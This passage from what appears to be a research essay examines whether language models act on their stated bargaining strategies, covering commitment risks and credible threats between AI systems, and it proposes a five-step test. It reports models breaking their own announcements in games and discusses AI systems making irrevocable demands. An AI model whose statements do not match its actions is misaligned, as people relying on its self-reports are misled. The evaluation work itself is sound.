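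A second reply is that developers don't need an accurate self-description if they can execute a stated policy as code or keep it in the prompt. Abels and colleagues' results suggest that prompts convey broad aims better than exact ones. Models told to value only their own payoff played as if they gave their partner's payoff about 5 percent of the weight they put on money. For models told to value only their partner's payoff, the share was 93 percent. But instructions meant to give money a third or a half of the total weight produced almost identical estimates, 47 and 48 percent. A prompt can probably make a model negotiate generously or selfishly, but it may not control how much the model gives away.

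Code is more reliable, but reliable commitments also carry risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each finds out too late that the other has done the same. If the demands had only been statements, either side could have backed down. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it also makes threats credible, and Clifton lists more effective threats among the possible downsides of this research. Getting models to act on their stated policies therefore makes bargaining safer only if those policies are compatible.

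Newer models may also show less of a mismatch, although the evidence varies with the kind of mismatch. In games with two options, GPT-5.4 mini could rarely have gained by acting more closely on its own estimates. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still went against many of their announcements, and how often they did so varied greatly between games. Better reasoning helps a model act on what it believes, but it doesn't give the model a reason to keep a promise when keeping it would lower its payoff.

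The sceptical argument is weakest when the model is an adviser. If a negotiator asks a model whether to make an irrevocable demand and follows its advice, the model's statement is the behaviour that matters, however the model would have played. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safer ways of bargaining, including irreversible commitments made without considering the alternatives. The charity says it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer to future ones.

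Whether findings carry over to later systems also depends on how training works. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* says that the value of further work on spite depends partly on how the goals a system develops early in training affect its long-term goals. If early goals persist, even a crude early measurement could be useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies personas, which it describes as bundles of correlated traits. If bargaining traits come in such bundles, a self-report about one trait could help predict others. Affonso's finding that cooperative models don't consistently demand less is evidence against the simplest version of this idea.

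### A test of stated bargaining strategies

A sound test has to keep the statement from changing to fit the play, and it has to put the model in situations where the statement could turn out to be wrong. It could have five steps:

1. Record the statement before play, along with the model version and the full prompt. Leave the statement out of the prompt during play, unless the aim is to test it as a policy.
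2. Write down the move that the statement predicts for each offer and history, and note where it predicts nothing.
3. Choose opponents that produce distinguishing histories. For "I reject anything below half", the proposer has to make several different offers below half, both early and late in the game. Some proposers should raise their offer after a rejection and others should not.
4. Repeat the test with different wordings of the question and the game, and swap the labels of the options.
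5. Report the results separately for forecasts, written policies, reasoning text and announcements. Compare each with a simple alternative, such as the model's description of a typical AI agent.

A one-round version with five offers (10, 20, 30, 40 and 50), ten wordings, and twenty trials of each combination would take 1,000 decisions per model. For a given offer and wording, twenty trials can show an acceptance rate above 5/6 only if the model accepts every time.

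The results for each wording matter as much as the average. Suppose a model always accepts an offer of 40 under five of the wordings and 60 percent of the time under the other five. Its average acceptance rate is 80 percent, which is below the threshold, so offering 40 every time would be unprofitable. A proposer that knows which wording applies can still gain by offering 40 only under the first five wordings, which is half of the negotiations.

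Two large evaluations from 2026 already include parts of this test.

| Part of the test | Affonso | Abels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statement recorded before play | No, only reasoning text written with each move | No, only instructions written by the researchers |
| Opponents | Fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and for 16 models also other models | Scripted partners whose rule the prompt disclosed |
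| Changes in wording | Random option labels and order, but no large-scale test of different stories or goals | One wording for each game and instruction |
| Repetition | Five trials per combination for 16 models, one for the nine frontier models | Ten trials of 100 scenarios and one of 400 others, for each game |
| Prediction of new situations | Not tested | Tested on unseen scenarios and across games |

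Affonso's single trials are a poor basis for estimating acceptance rates, because one acceptance is compatible with almost any rate. Abels and colleagues repeated enough scenarios to estimate how variable the choices were, but they used only one wording, so they can't tell a lasting tendency from a reaction to a particular phrase. A real negotiator, unlike the models in their games, also has to work out what the other side will do. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests match real deployments.

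Other experiments in earlier sections did record statements before play, including the private plans that Shi and colleagues collected and the strategies that Gemma 3 declared. Both evaluations in the table could do the same with little extra work. Before the first round, the researchers could describe each scripted opponent to the model and ask how it would respond to each possible move. They could then score the answers against the model's play in the games they already run.
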